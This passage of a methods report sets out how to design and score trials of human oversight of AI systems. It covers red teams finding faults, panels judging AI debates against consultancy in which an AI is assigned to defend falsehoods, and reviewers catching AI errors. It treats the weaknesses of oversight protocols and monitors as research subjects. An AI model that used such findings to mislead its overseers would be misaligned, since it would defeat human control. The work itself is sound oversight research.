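Researchers can count infections in a surgical trial, but they have to decide how to score red teams, because two teams may find entirely different faults in the same AI system. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) faced this problem in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the American research organization RAND of whether access to an AI chatbot helped teams plan a biological attack in a role-playing exercise. The study tested AI assistance rather than an oversight protocol, but it shows how much the results of adversarial teamwork vary.

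The main comparison had twelve teams of three, each with seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Each team was randomly assigned one of four scenarios and either internet access alone or internet access plus a chatbot. Four biology experts and four security experts rated each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9, discussed their ratings at a two-day meeting and then gave final ratings. A team's score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational ratings (the square root of their product), so a plan that was strong in only one respect scored badly.

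| | Internet only | With chatbot A | With chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than the four without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). The chatbots were from summer 2023, so this result is out of date.

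Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a larger trial with newer models. In it, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with 77 randomly assigned to use AI and 76 to use only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group. That is only nine people in all, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The main outcome also left out the 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. A red-teaming trial would have the same problems if it counted only catastrophic faults, so its main outcome should not be a very rare event. The participants worked alone, so the trial can't show how much teams vary.

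### What twelve teams could detect

The scores in the table have a pooled standard deviation of about 0.89 points within the two groups (with and without a chatbot). The t-test that Mouton and colleagues appear to have used gives a standard error of about 0.46 for the difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1.2 points lower with a chatbot to 0.8 points higher.

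With so few teams, a true difference has to be about 3.1 standard errors, or about 1.4 points, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the test assumes equal variation in both groups, the difference has to be about 1.7 points. Mouton and colleagues put the detectable difference at about 1.0. That is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant, and the trial would have missed a true difference of that size about half the time.

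The sample-size formula for two proportions also works for averages if twice the squared standard deviation replaces the part in square brackets. With a standard deviation of 0.89, a trial needs about 14 teams per arm to detect a difference of 1 point, including one added to correct for the small sample. Detecting a difference of half a point takes about 50 teams per arm. Detecting a true difference of 0.22 points would take more than 250, far more than the tenfold increase in sample size that Mouton and colleagues suggest.

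Some of the variation came from the scenarios, since every group averaged more in scenario 2 than in scenario 1. If researchers compare teams only with others in the same scenario, the standard deviation falls to about 0.76, and 10 teams per arm are enough to detect a difference of 1 point. This estimate is based on twelve teams and could be well off, but it is a reason to give every team the same task.

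Shorter exercises would also help. The twelve teams could spend up to 2,880 hours in total (12 × 3 × 80). If each member worked for 20 hours, the same total would be enough for 48 teams. With 24 teams per arm, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.7 points if scores varied no more than in the longer exercise. They might vary more, because luck matters more in a short exercise. Short exercises also favour faults that are quick to find.

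### Who is on the team

Mouton and colleagues also placed three additional teams in scenario 3. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of experienced chatbot users, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition seemed to matter more than its access to AI. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, drew the same lesson, noting that the third team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams in the main comparison.

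The evidence for this is thin. All three teams had a chatbot, and the researchers chose their members for their backgrounds, so other differences between these people could explain their scores. The third team also started late. Only four experts rated its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point still leaves the third team well ahead of every other team in the scenario. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success to diligent reading rather than skill with chatbots, which suggests that job title or field is a poor guide to how well a person will do.

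### Do the instructions matter?

Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual, 190 automated) for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and identified thirteen ways in which instructions differ. Some instructions ask for any harmful behaviour, while others name a single risk. Definitions of harm range from detailed to none at all, and time limits range from thirty minutes to two weeks. Other differences include the expertise required, the roles people take, how they report their findings and what they are paid.

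The researchers then varied the instructions in a simulation. They rewrote five real sets of instructions for three areas of risk and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five AI models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 were usable. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. They succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4% without) and less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1% against 18.7% without).

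The last two comparisons provide weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. Every version of a text kept the original's examples and definitions, so the researchers were in effect comparing only five texts, which also differed in other ways. The trial of private verdicts would have the same problem if it used only five teams, however many code changes they reviewed.

More importantly, all the attackers were AI models. The original instructions were written for people, who may skim them, argue about them or forget them after an hour. A definition of harm that made the AI attacker less successful might help a human team agree on what to look for. The simulation can help identify which features of instructions are worth testing, but measuring their effect on human teams requires a trial with human teams.

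### A trial of two procedures

Suppose the software company has built an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, and wants to know how its red teams should work. Under the open procedure, three people organize themselves to find ways the assistant could harm customers or the company. Under the structured procedure, the team has the same goal but also receives a list of harms, with a short definition and an example of each. One member leads the testing, another reproduces and records each fault, and the third tracks what the team hasn't tried. They swap these roles each day.

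If the structured teams do better, the company won't know whether the list or the roles helped. It could find out by assigning the two features separately, so that a quarter of the teams get both, a quarter get neither, and the rest get one or the other. Every team then contributes to both comparisons. This works best if the list helps equally with and without roles. The simpler trial is enough if the company only wants to choose between two complete procedures.

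Few companies have dozens of red teams, so the company would probably have to form new teams from employees and outside contractors. As with private verdicts, the results might not apply to established teams, which may already have a division of labour that works better.

The company should balance expertise across teams before it assigns them to procedures. Each person first spends two hours practicing on an old version of the assistant. The organizers then form teams with a similar mix of skills, for example at least one person who knows security and one who knows the customers' problems. They rank the teams by their members' practice scores and divide the ranking into blocks of four. In each block, they randomly assign two teams to the open procedure and two to the structured one. The analysis adjusts for the practice scores.

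All teams test the same frozen version of the assistant, with the same settings, for 20 hours. Each team has its own copy, which contains no real customer data and will never be released. Teams must not share findings until everyone has finished. Both arms have the same pay and the same limits on exposure to disturbing material. The pay should be fixed, since a bonus per fault would encourage teams to report trivial ones.

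The frozen version contains perhaps 20 seeded faults in addition to its natural ones. One seeded fault might make the assistant reveal a fictitious customer's address, and another might make it promise refunds that the company doesn't offer. Whoever plants the faults should not have seen the structured procedure's list of harms. If all the seeded faults match items on the list, structured teams will do well on them even if the list distracts the teams from faults that aren't on it.

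### Counting distinct faults

The main outcome should be the number of distinct faults a team finds, weighted by severity, per hour of team time. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar measure for automated systems, counting unique, confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time, and reports their severity separately.

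The scorers first have to confirm that each reported fault is real. An AI system can respond differently to the same input, so they should repeat each test, say ten times, on an untouched copy of the system. A fault that appears in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten. The scorers should decide in advance how many times the fault must appear for a report to pass, and state how many of each team's reports failed.

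Two blinded scorers then remove duplicates by independently sorting the reports into distinct faults. They need a rule, such as treating two reports as the same fault if a single repair would fix both. Without such a rule, a team could submit forty variations on one weakness and appear to have found forty faults.

Blinded experts then grade each distinct fault. The company sets the weights before the trial begins. Here is an example with two teams that each worked for 20 hours:

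| | Open procedure | Structured procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults (1 point each) | 12 | 6 |
| Serious faults (3 points each) | 4 | 5 |
| Critical faults (10 points each) | 0 | 1 |
| Distinct faults | 16 | 12 |
| Points | 24 | 31 |
| Points per team-hour | 1.20 | 1.55 |

The open team found more faults, but the structured team scored higher. If a critical fault counted for only 3 points, the teams would tie at 24. The report should therefore give the unweighted fault counts for each grade next to the main result.

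Timing should start when teams begin reading their instructions, because assigning roles is part of the procedure. All teams should also work the full 20 hours. Faults usually become harder to find as the obvious ones run out, so a team that stops after five hours could find many faults per hour and still miss most of them.

The company needs a pilot to choose the number of teams. Suppose teams in the pilot average 24 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The trial then needs about 32 teams per arm to detect a 30% improvement. If practice scores correlate at 0.7 with the results, adjusting for them reduces this to about 17 per arm. Those 34 teams would work 2,040 hours in total, fewer than the RAND study allowed its twelve teams.

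### Why not use the attack success rate?

The most common measure in AI red-teaming is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed or of harmful goals that are achieved. It is easy to calculate, but in a trial of teams it rewards exploiting the same weakness repeatedly over finding new ones. Suppose one team makes 100 attempts and succeeds 60 times with the same weakness, while another makes 100 attempts and finds ten different weaknesses once each. The first team has a success rate of 60% and the second only 10%, but the company learns far more from the second.

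The rate also depends on how many tries each goal gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and a request counted as a success if the most promising response was harmful. The second method had one final response per request. If a single try works 1% of the time, at least one of 392 will work 98% of the time, so the two figures measure different things.

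The choice of requests also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from another study and found only one where an answer would clearly break the provider's rules. Errors in judging can also distort a comparison. In their example, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and an automated judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The same could happen in the company's trial if one procedure led teams to write longer or stranger inputs that confused the judge.

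Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a high success rate against unsafe systems doesn't make a red team's verdict informative. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptably safe ones. It is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one (15% versus 10%). For a team that also breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, the ratio is 9. Kaur's rates are hypothetical, but the argument doesn't depend on measurements of real teams.

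Counting distinct faults shows which procedure finds more of what is wrong with the same system, which is the question in this trial. Kaur's problem is broader, and the count doesn't solve it, because a long list of faults can't show by itself whether a system is acceptably safe.

### Estimating the faults nobody found

After the exercise, the company will want to know how many faults remain. One possible method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate how many animals live in a forest. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many of the next catch are marked. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

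Suppose one team finds 30 faults, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all faults, its 24 faults imply a total of 60:

total = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together, the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, so an estimated 18 remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes the estimate imprecise. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 42 to 75, so there could be almost no faults left or more than 30.

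The estimate is usually too low because some faults are easier to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes it look as if they have found most of what exists. Suppose the assistant really has 90 faults:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number that exist | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| First team finds | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Second team finds | 12 | 12 | 24 |
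| Expected overlap | 9.6 | 2.4 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 60, but 48 faults remain, not 18. The formula allows for one team being better than the other, but not for some faults being hard for both teams to find. Teams with similar training or the same list of harms will also tend to look in the same places, which has the same effect.

Studies of software inspection confirm the bias. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on documents that professionals at NASA had inspected and that contained a known number of faults. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the versions that allowed some faults to be harder to find than others did best, with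 typical errors of 5% to 16%. But these inspectors were individuals reading documents, and red teams attacking an AI system may vary much more in what they try.

The estimate can also be too high. If two teams deliberately divide the work, they will find few of the same faults, even if there are few faults in total. Missed duplicates also raise the estimate. If the scorers miss two of the 12 shared faults, the estimated total rises from 60 to 72. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes a simulation with records of AI agents' actions. The 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time when the records had exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when the method matched them by what the actions did. Nothing in the results revealed the problem. Red-team reports have no exact identifiers, so the estimate depends on the scorers' rule for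 recognizing duplicates.

The company can partly check capture-recapture by applying it to the seeded faults alone, since it knows there are 20. If the estimate is 15, the method has missed a quarter of them. It will probably miss a larger share of the natural faults, because seeded faults are often easier to find.

None of this affects the comparison between the two procedures, because both arms test the same assistant and so have the same unknown number of faults to find. The company needs the estimate only to decide whether to keep testing, and should treat it as a rough minimum.

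### Does a standard procedure stifle creativity?

Red-teamers might object to standardization because their work depends on trying things nobody thought to write down. Mouton and colleagues also warn that too much standardization produces "brittle solutions" that protect against a short list of expected threats and leave a system open to everything else. But they still want future studies to standardize teams' skills and remove variation that makes comparisons unfair.

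These two views are compatible, because a trial can give every team the same target, time limit and scoring rule without standardizing their attacks. Teams using the open procedure choose all their own attacks. The structured procedure may well narrow a team's search, and the trial is designed to test whether it does.

The simulations by Feffer and colleagues partly support the objection. In two of the three risk areas, AI attackers succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. But in the third, they succeeded most often with the most specific instructions, so less guidance is not always better.

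The main outcome could still miss a loss of variety in the faults that teams find. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the primary aim of red-teaming as a view of a system's entire "harm surface", so coverage matters as well as speed. For example, if every structured team finds the same 10 faults and each open team finds a random 8 out of 40, the structured teams have the higher average score. But five structured teams would find only 10 different faults between them, while five open teams would find about 27.

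The company should therefore report a second outcome, the number of distinct faults that five teams from the same arm find between them, averaged over many random selections of five. It can test the difference between arms with a permutation test that reassigns teams to arms only within their blocks. A company that always uses a single red team can rely on the average score, but one that uses several should give more weight to the combined count.

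The objection is strongest for very rare discoveries. The most valuable result of a year of red-teaming may be one catastrophic fault that one unusual team found by ignoring the plan. If 5% of open teams and 1% of structured teams found such a fault, a trial would need about 280 teams per arm to detect the difference, and no company will run a trial that large. A company that fears a single catastrophic fault more than many ordinary ones has good reason to leave some teams free to work as they like, even if the structured procedure has the higher average score.

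## How should a trial of panels judging AI debates be designed?

Scoring is simpler for debate panels than for red teams, because every panel chooses between the same two answers. If researchers know which answer is right, they can count correct verdicts. Choosing what to compare debate with is harder, because debate's apparent benefit depends on how often the AI in the comparison group is right.

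### Debate against an AI that is wrong half the time

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two AIs argue about a story that the AIs could read and the judges could not. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. But in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when judges can see the text. Some of the benefit in experiments like this therefore seems to come from debaters quoting passages the judge has never read.

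*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19 instead. Of its 68 judges, half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy defended a randomly chosen side. Judges gave a verdict before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

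| Correct verdicts | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

The overall difference of 10 points after the session was statistically significant, but the difference of 4.7 points among sceptical judges was not. Judges averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that only about 51 of the 68 judges judged any debates. Some of the difference may reflect who took part, though the two sets of judges started at similar levels.

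Consultancy did badly largely because the consultant was wrong about half the time. In the study, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and in 37% when it defended a falsehood. If those rates stayed the same, judges would be right 70% of the time with a consultant that was right 70% of the time, which would match debate, and 79% of the time with one that was right 90% of the time. Judges would probably trust a more reliable consultant more, which would change both rates. Making the consultant wrong half the time is still useful because it supplies plenty of cases in which the AI misleads people, but a manager whose AI is usually right can't expect a 10-point gain from switching to debate.

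### When people know the AI is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied "open consultancy", in which the AI gives the answer it prefers. They first reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer took fewer conversational turns on average than those who didn't (4.5 compared with 5.6). They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the AI on the rest.

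That strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the rest, getting 70 right. The AI also gets 70 right, including 42 of the 60 that the person doesn't know. If the person answers the 40 they know and accepts the AI's answers to the other 60, together they score 82, even though the person hasn't caught any mistakes by examining the AI's arguments. Their advantage over the AI alone disappears once the AI correctly answers every question the person knows.

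Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 192 people, who answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The AI's own answers were right 75% of the time. Everyone could chat with the AI, and a randomly chosen half first read its arguments for both answers. People who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant overall benefit. Neither group did better than the AI.

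The extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds an exploratory analysis in which the arguments did help when the AI was wrong. People who read both sides also moved less towards the AI's answer in general, which helps when the AI is wrong but can hurt when it is right.

In the second experiment, 106 people each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The half who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Some treated their failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation.

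Neither experiment tested a debate with several rounds, so the results don't contradict the COVID-19 study, but they show that simply trusting the AI can be hard to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol had done better than open consultancy with a leading model. A trial of panels should therefore report the score people would get by always accepting the AI's preferred answer.

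### Why AI judges cannot stand in for people

Experiments with AI judges are much cheaper, but their results are mixed. Elasky and colleagues had a weaker AI decide whether a stronger one had solved a programming or logic problem. Adding an AI critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Later rebuttals led to almost no further improvement in the verdicts.

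*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AIs try to settle their disagreement step by step. The collaborative format worked better than debate for the weakest AI judge but worse for two stronger ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

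These experiments can help researchers choose which debate format to test, but they don't predict how a panel of people will behave. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and they don't hold back to avoid offending colleagues, as people may. People and models can also react to the same protocol in opposite ways. In the same study, consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 81.

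One result from AI judges should be tested with people. When three judges from the same model deliberated, a judge who was the only one with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the pattern reversed.

### Has anyone tested panels that talk?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* appears to be the only debate experiment in which human judges discussed their verdicts. According to the paper, earlier experiments used a single judge for each debate. In one part of the study, 127 people read a debate about a scientific topic, gave a private verdict, and then joined a text chat with one to three other judges. A coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. The judges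 then gave their verdicts again.

Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate and was 62% after the discussion. During the discussion, six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. So the discussion made people more confident but not more accurate. Even if each person is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the discussion's effect on accuracy runs from about 6 points lower to 5 points higher. A longer discussion might have had a larger effect.

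The researchers also formed 72 nominal panels afterwards by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes. The majority was right in 62.5% of the panels. Giving more weight to confident members raised this to 65.3%, a difference of only two panels. The members came from three separate experiments and weren't randomly assigned to vote rather than talk, so these figures can't show whether voting or discussion works better.

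Nobody held a discussion after a consultancy, so the study can't show whether panels that talk still benefit from debate. Its comparison of debate and consultancy for single judges also has problems. Consultancy judges could ask questions, while debate judges read a fixed transcript. Pay averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. The consultancy group started at 51% accuracy and the debate group at 41%. Their final scores differed by 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24.

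### What voting achieves without discussion

A panel can do better than its members even if they never speak. If five judges are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ = 0.76

Voting alone therefore raises accuracy from 65% to 76%, so a fair test of discussion needs nominal panels. But voting lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

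Judges who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, an average of 65%. The majority of five such judges would be right on 99% of the easy questions and 32% of the hard ones, which also averages about 65%, so voting would add almost no accuracy.

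A cancer-diagnosis experiment shows how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of majority voting. In *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), medical trainees classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. The 84 trainees who never had AI assistance were right 67.8% of the time. The researchers calculated the majority verdict for every possible group of three, and these simulated committees were right 70.5% of the time.

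They compared this with a benchmark of 75.6%, the accuracy the same committees would have if their members' errors were independent. For each committee, they used the members' individual accuracies to calculate the chance that at least two of the three would be right. Voting gained 2.7 points, about a third of the 7.8 points that independent errors would have allowed. The benchmark uses each person's average over all scans, so the shortfall is partly due to some scans being harder than others.

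Shared training can increase the problem. Trainees who learned from cases with AI annotations and then worked without AI were individually more accurate (71.0%), but their committees reached only 73.3%, further below their benchmark of 79.7%. Members of a debate panel all read the same transcript, so all five could believe the same misleading argument. Discussion might correct the error if one member notices the flaw, or spread it if the most persuasive member does not.

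### Crossing debate with discussion

Researchers can separate these effects with a two-by-two trial. They randomly assign each panel of five to debate or consultancy, and either to deliberate or to work as a nominal panel.

The panels should judge specific claims about one contested subject, such as vaccines, so that each member has a general attitude that may mislead them. A survey some weeks earlier identifies people with mainstream and sceptical views. A computer then randomly forms panels of five, half with three mainstream members and half with three sceptics, and divides both kinds equally among the four conditions. Members don't learn each other's views in advance. Because the panels are newly formed, the results may not apply to established teams.

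All panels read transcripts written in advance. The two debaters each get three turns of 100 words, and the consultant gets 600 words, so everyone has the same amount to read. Judges can't ask questions. This makes the task less realistic, but if they could, five people working separately would get five different sets of answers, while a deliberating panel would get one.

For each claim, members have five minutes to read the transcript and record a private verdict. Deliberating panels then talk for eight minutes. Members of nominal panels spend the same eight minutes rereading the transcript and writing down their reasons, because otherwise any apparent benefit of discussion could come from the extra time. Everyone then gives a second private verdict. In both kinds of panel, the official verdict is the majority of its five members' second verdicts, so that differences in vote counting can't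 affect the comparison. Supervisors should make sure nobody looks up the answers.

The trial uses 80 claims in four sets of 20. Each set goes to the same number of panels in every condition, so no condition gets easier claims. For each claim, half of the consultancy panels read a consultant defending the truth and half read one defending the falsehood. Panels get no feedback until the end. Judging 20 claims takes about five hours, which researchers can split into two sessions.

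The first private verdicts show whether a correct minority persuaded the others or gave in. But they can't replace the nominal panels, because people who expect a discussion may read more carefully, or less carefully if they rely on the others.

Members also state how likely each of their verdicts is to be right, from 50% to 100%. Researchers can score these ratings with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by always saying 50%. Confidence matters in a panel because discussion could make members surer without changing their accuracy, and a manager might then not ask for a second opinion.

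The trial should mainly compare the accuracy of panel verdicts under debate with their accuracy under consultancy, averaged over deliberating and nominal panels. An organization that has already chosen debate would instead mainly compare deliberating panels with nominal ones. Either way, the report should give consultancy results separately for true and false advice, so readers can work out what to expect from an AI that is right more than half the time.

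Suppose consultancy panels are right 65% of the time and debate panels 75%. With 20 claims per panel and an ICC of 0.05, the usual formula gives about 32 panels each for debate and consultancy, or 64 panels and 320 people in total. The analysis should use the model with team and case effects from the sample-size section, since every claim appears in all four conditions.

### Does debate still help a panel that argues?

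Debate may help people who judge alone but add nothing to a panel that already argues. If a member of a consultancy panel raises the objection that a second AI would have raised, the second AI is redundant. The results might then look like this:

| Correct panel verdicts | Nominal panels | Deliberating panels |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 62% | 72% |
| Debate | 74% | 74% |
| Benefit of debate | 12 points | 2 points |

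The average benefit of 7 points describes neither kind of panel. The gap between 12 and 2 is the interaction, here 10 points.

Deliberation could also increase the benefit of debate. In a consultancy about an unfamiliar subject, members who doubt the AI may have no facts to challenge it with, so discussion doesn't help them. A debate would give them those facts, and one member who understood the decisive point could explain it to the rest. Debate might then add 2 points to nominal panels and 12 to deliberating ones.

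The factor of four that Kelly and colleagues give for subgroup comparisons also applies here: an interaction needs about four times as many panels as a main effect of the same size. Let N be the total number of panels and σ² the variance of one panel's score. The main effect compares two halves of the trial, so its variance is

σ² ÷ (N/2) + σ² ÷ (N/2) = 4σ² ÷ N

The interaction is a difference between two differences. It combines the averages of all four conditions, each based on only a quarter of the panels:

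4 × σ² ÷ (N/4) = 16σ² ÷ N

Its variance is four times as large, so detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 256 panels, or 1,280 people. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes more than 1,000 panels. The 64-panel trial could reliably detect only an interaction of about 20 points or more.

Such estimates can be imprecise even with 896 sessions, as in the COVID-19 study. Debate's advantage there was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but chance could explain the difference because the odds ratio for the interaction was 1.55, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74.

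Researchers with 64 panels should report the interaction with its interval, and should not treat a nonsignificant result as evidence that there is no interaction. An organization that always lets its panels talk doesn't need to estimate it. It can have all 64 panels deliberate and compare debate with consultancy.

### Questions with known answers

The trial can score verdicts only if somebody knows the truth, but people need oversight most when nobody can easily check the AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a further conflict, because people tend to hold their strongest opinions on political subjects, where there is often no agreed answer. The researchers chose little-known scientific developments instead, and wrote the true and false statements themselves without having specialists check them. A trial of panels should pay specialists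 to check its statements.

An AI told to defend a falsehood may also argue differently from one that believes it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI debaters argued more persuasively for positions they already held. That experiment used subjective questions, so the result may not apply to factual ones. If it does, trials in which the AI knows the truth will make debate look better at exposing sincere mistakes than it is.

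Researchers can include genuine AI errors, as Recchia and colleagues did. Specialists first verify the answers to a large set of questions. The researchers then select some questions that the AI gets wrong without being told to. One debater defends the AI's wrong answer and the other defends the right one.

Researchers can also vary the difficulty of the claims. Some might take an hour's reading to check, others might need a specialist, and others a specialist working for a week. If debate's advantage falls from 15 points to 10 and then to 5 across these levels, there would be little reason to expect it to hold for even harder questions. A steady advantage would be more encouraging, but it might still disappear on harder questions. Elasky and colleagues found that their critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing a wrong answer, and on some questions the opposing AI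 won't know the answer either.

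## How should a trial of teams reviewing AI work be designed?

Someone reviewing a code change or a legal file usually has only the work itself, perhaps with an AI's recommendation attached, whereas a debate judge hears both sides of a question. Most experiments on this kind of review involve people working alone, but they help show what a trial of teams should measure.

### What people miss when they review alone

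In the United States, a court can rule against someone who never responds to a lawsuit, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that checks seven such requirements in debt cases and cites the passages behind its recommendations. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review real cases with or without it, and analysed 204 evaluations per arm. They call a student with the assistant a "team", but no students worked together.

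Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for students without it, and took a quarter less time on each. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students barely improved on it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, so the results are not fully independent. But even with an intraclass correlation of 0.2 (a design effect of 3.2), the gain in accuracy would still be statistically significant.

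The evidence about serious errors is much weaker. Only 11 of the 204 evaluations in each arm concerned a case that the court should have rejected outright. Students without the assistant caught eight of these and students with it caught nine. Any requirement a student had not finished after ten minutes also counted as satisfied, so some misses may be timeouts. The software company should plant enough serious faults to measure separately how often reviewers catch them, and it should record unfinished reviews as unfinished.

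*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarizes an experiment from *npj Digital Medicine* in which an AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while its reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 18 reported it when asked directly.

One group formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, the first remedy on Mitchell and colleagues' list. They did no better overall, and in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, chance may explain much of that gap. The last block was also unusually hard, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and images. This result doesn't mean that private verdicts will fail, because they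 protect reviewers from each other's opinions rather than from an AI's. But it is a reason not to assume that forming a view first always helps.

People may also treat an AI's mistakes differently depending on whether the AI errs too high or too low. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 that was plainly wrong. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. About half of the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI had.

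When a mark was too low and labelled as a colleague's, teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points away from the fair one. Labelling the mark as an AI's increased this gap by about 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Teachers therefore corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them.

The equivalent in code review is an AI checker wrongly flagging a sound change. If the company uses an AI checker, its trial needs both sound changes with false warnings and faulty changes with false approvals. Every planted change should also carry the same label as the agent's real work.

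### Two committees reviewing the same papers

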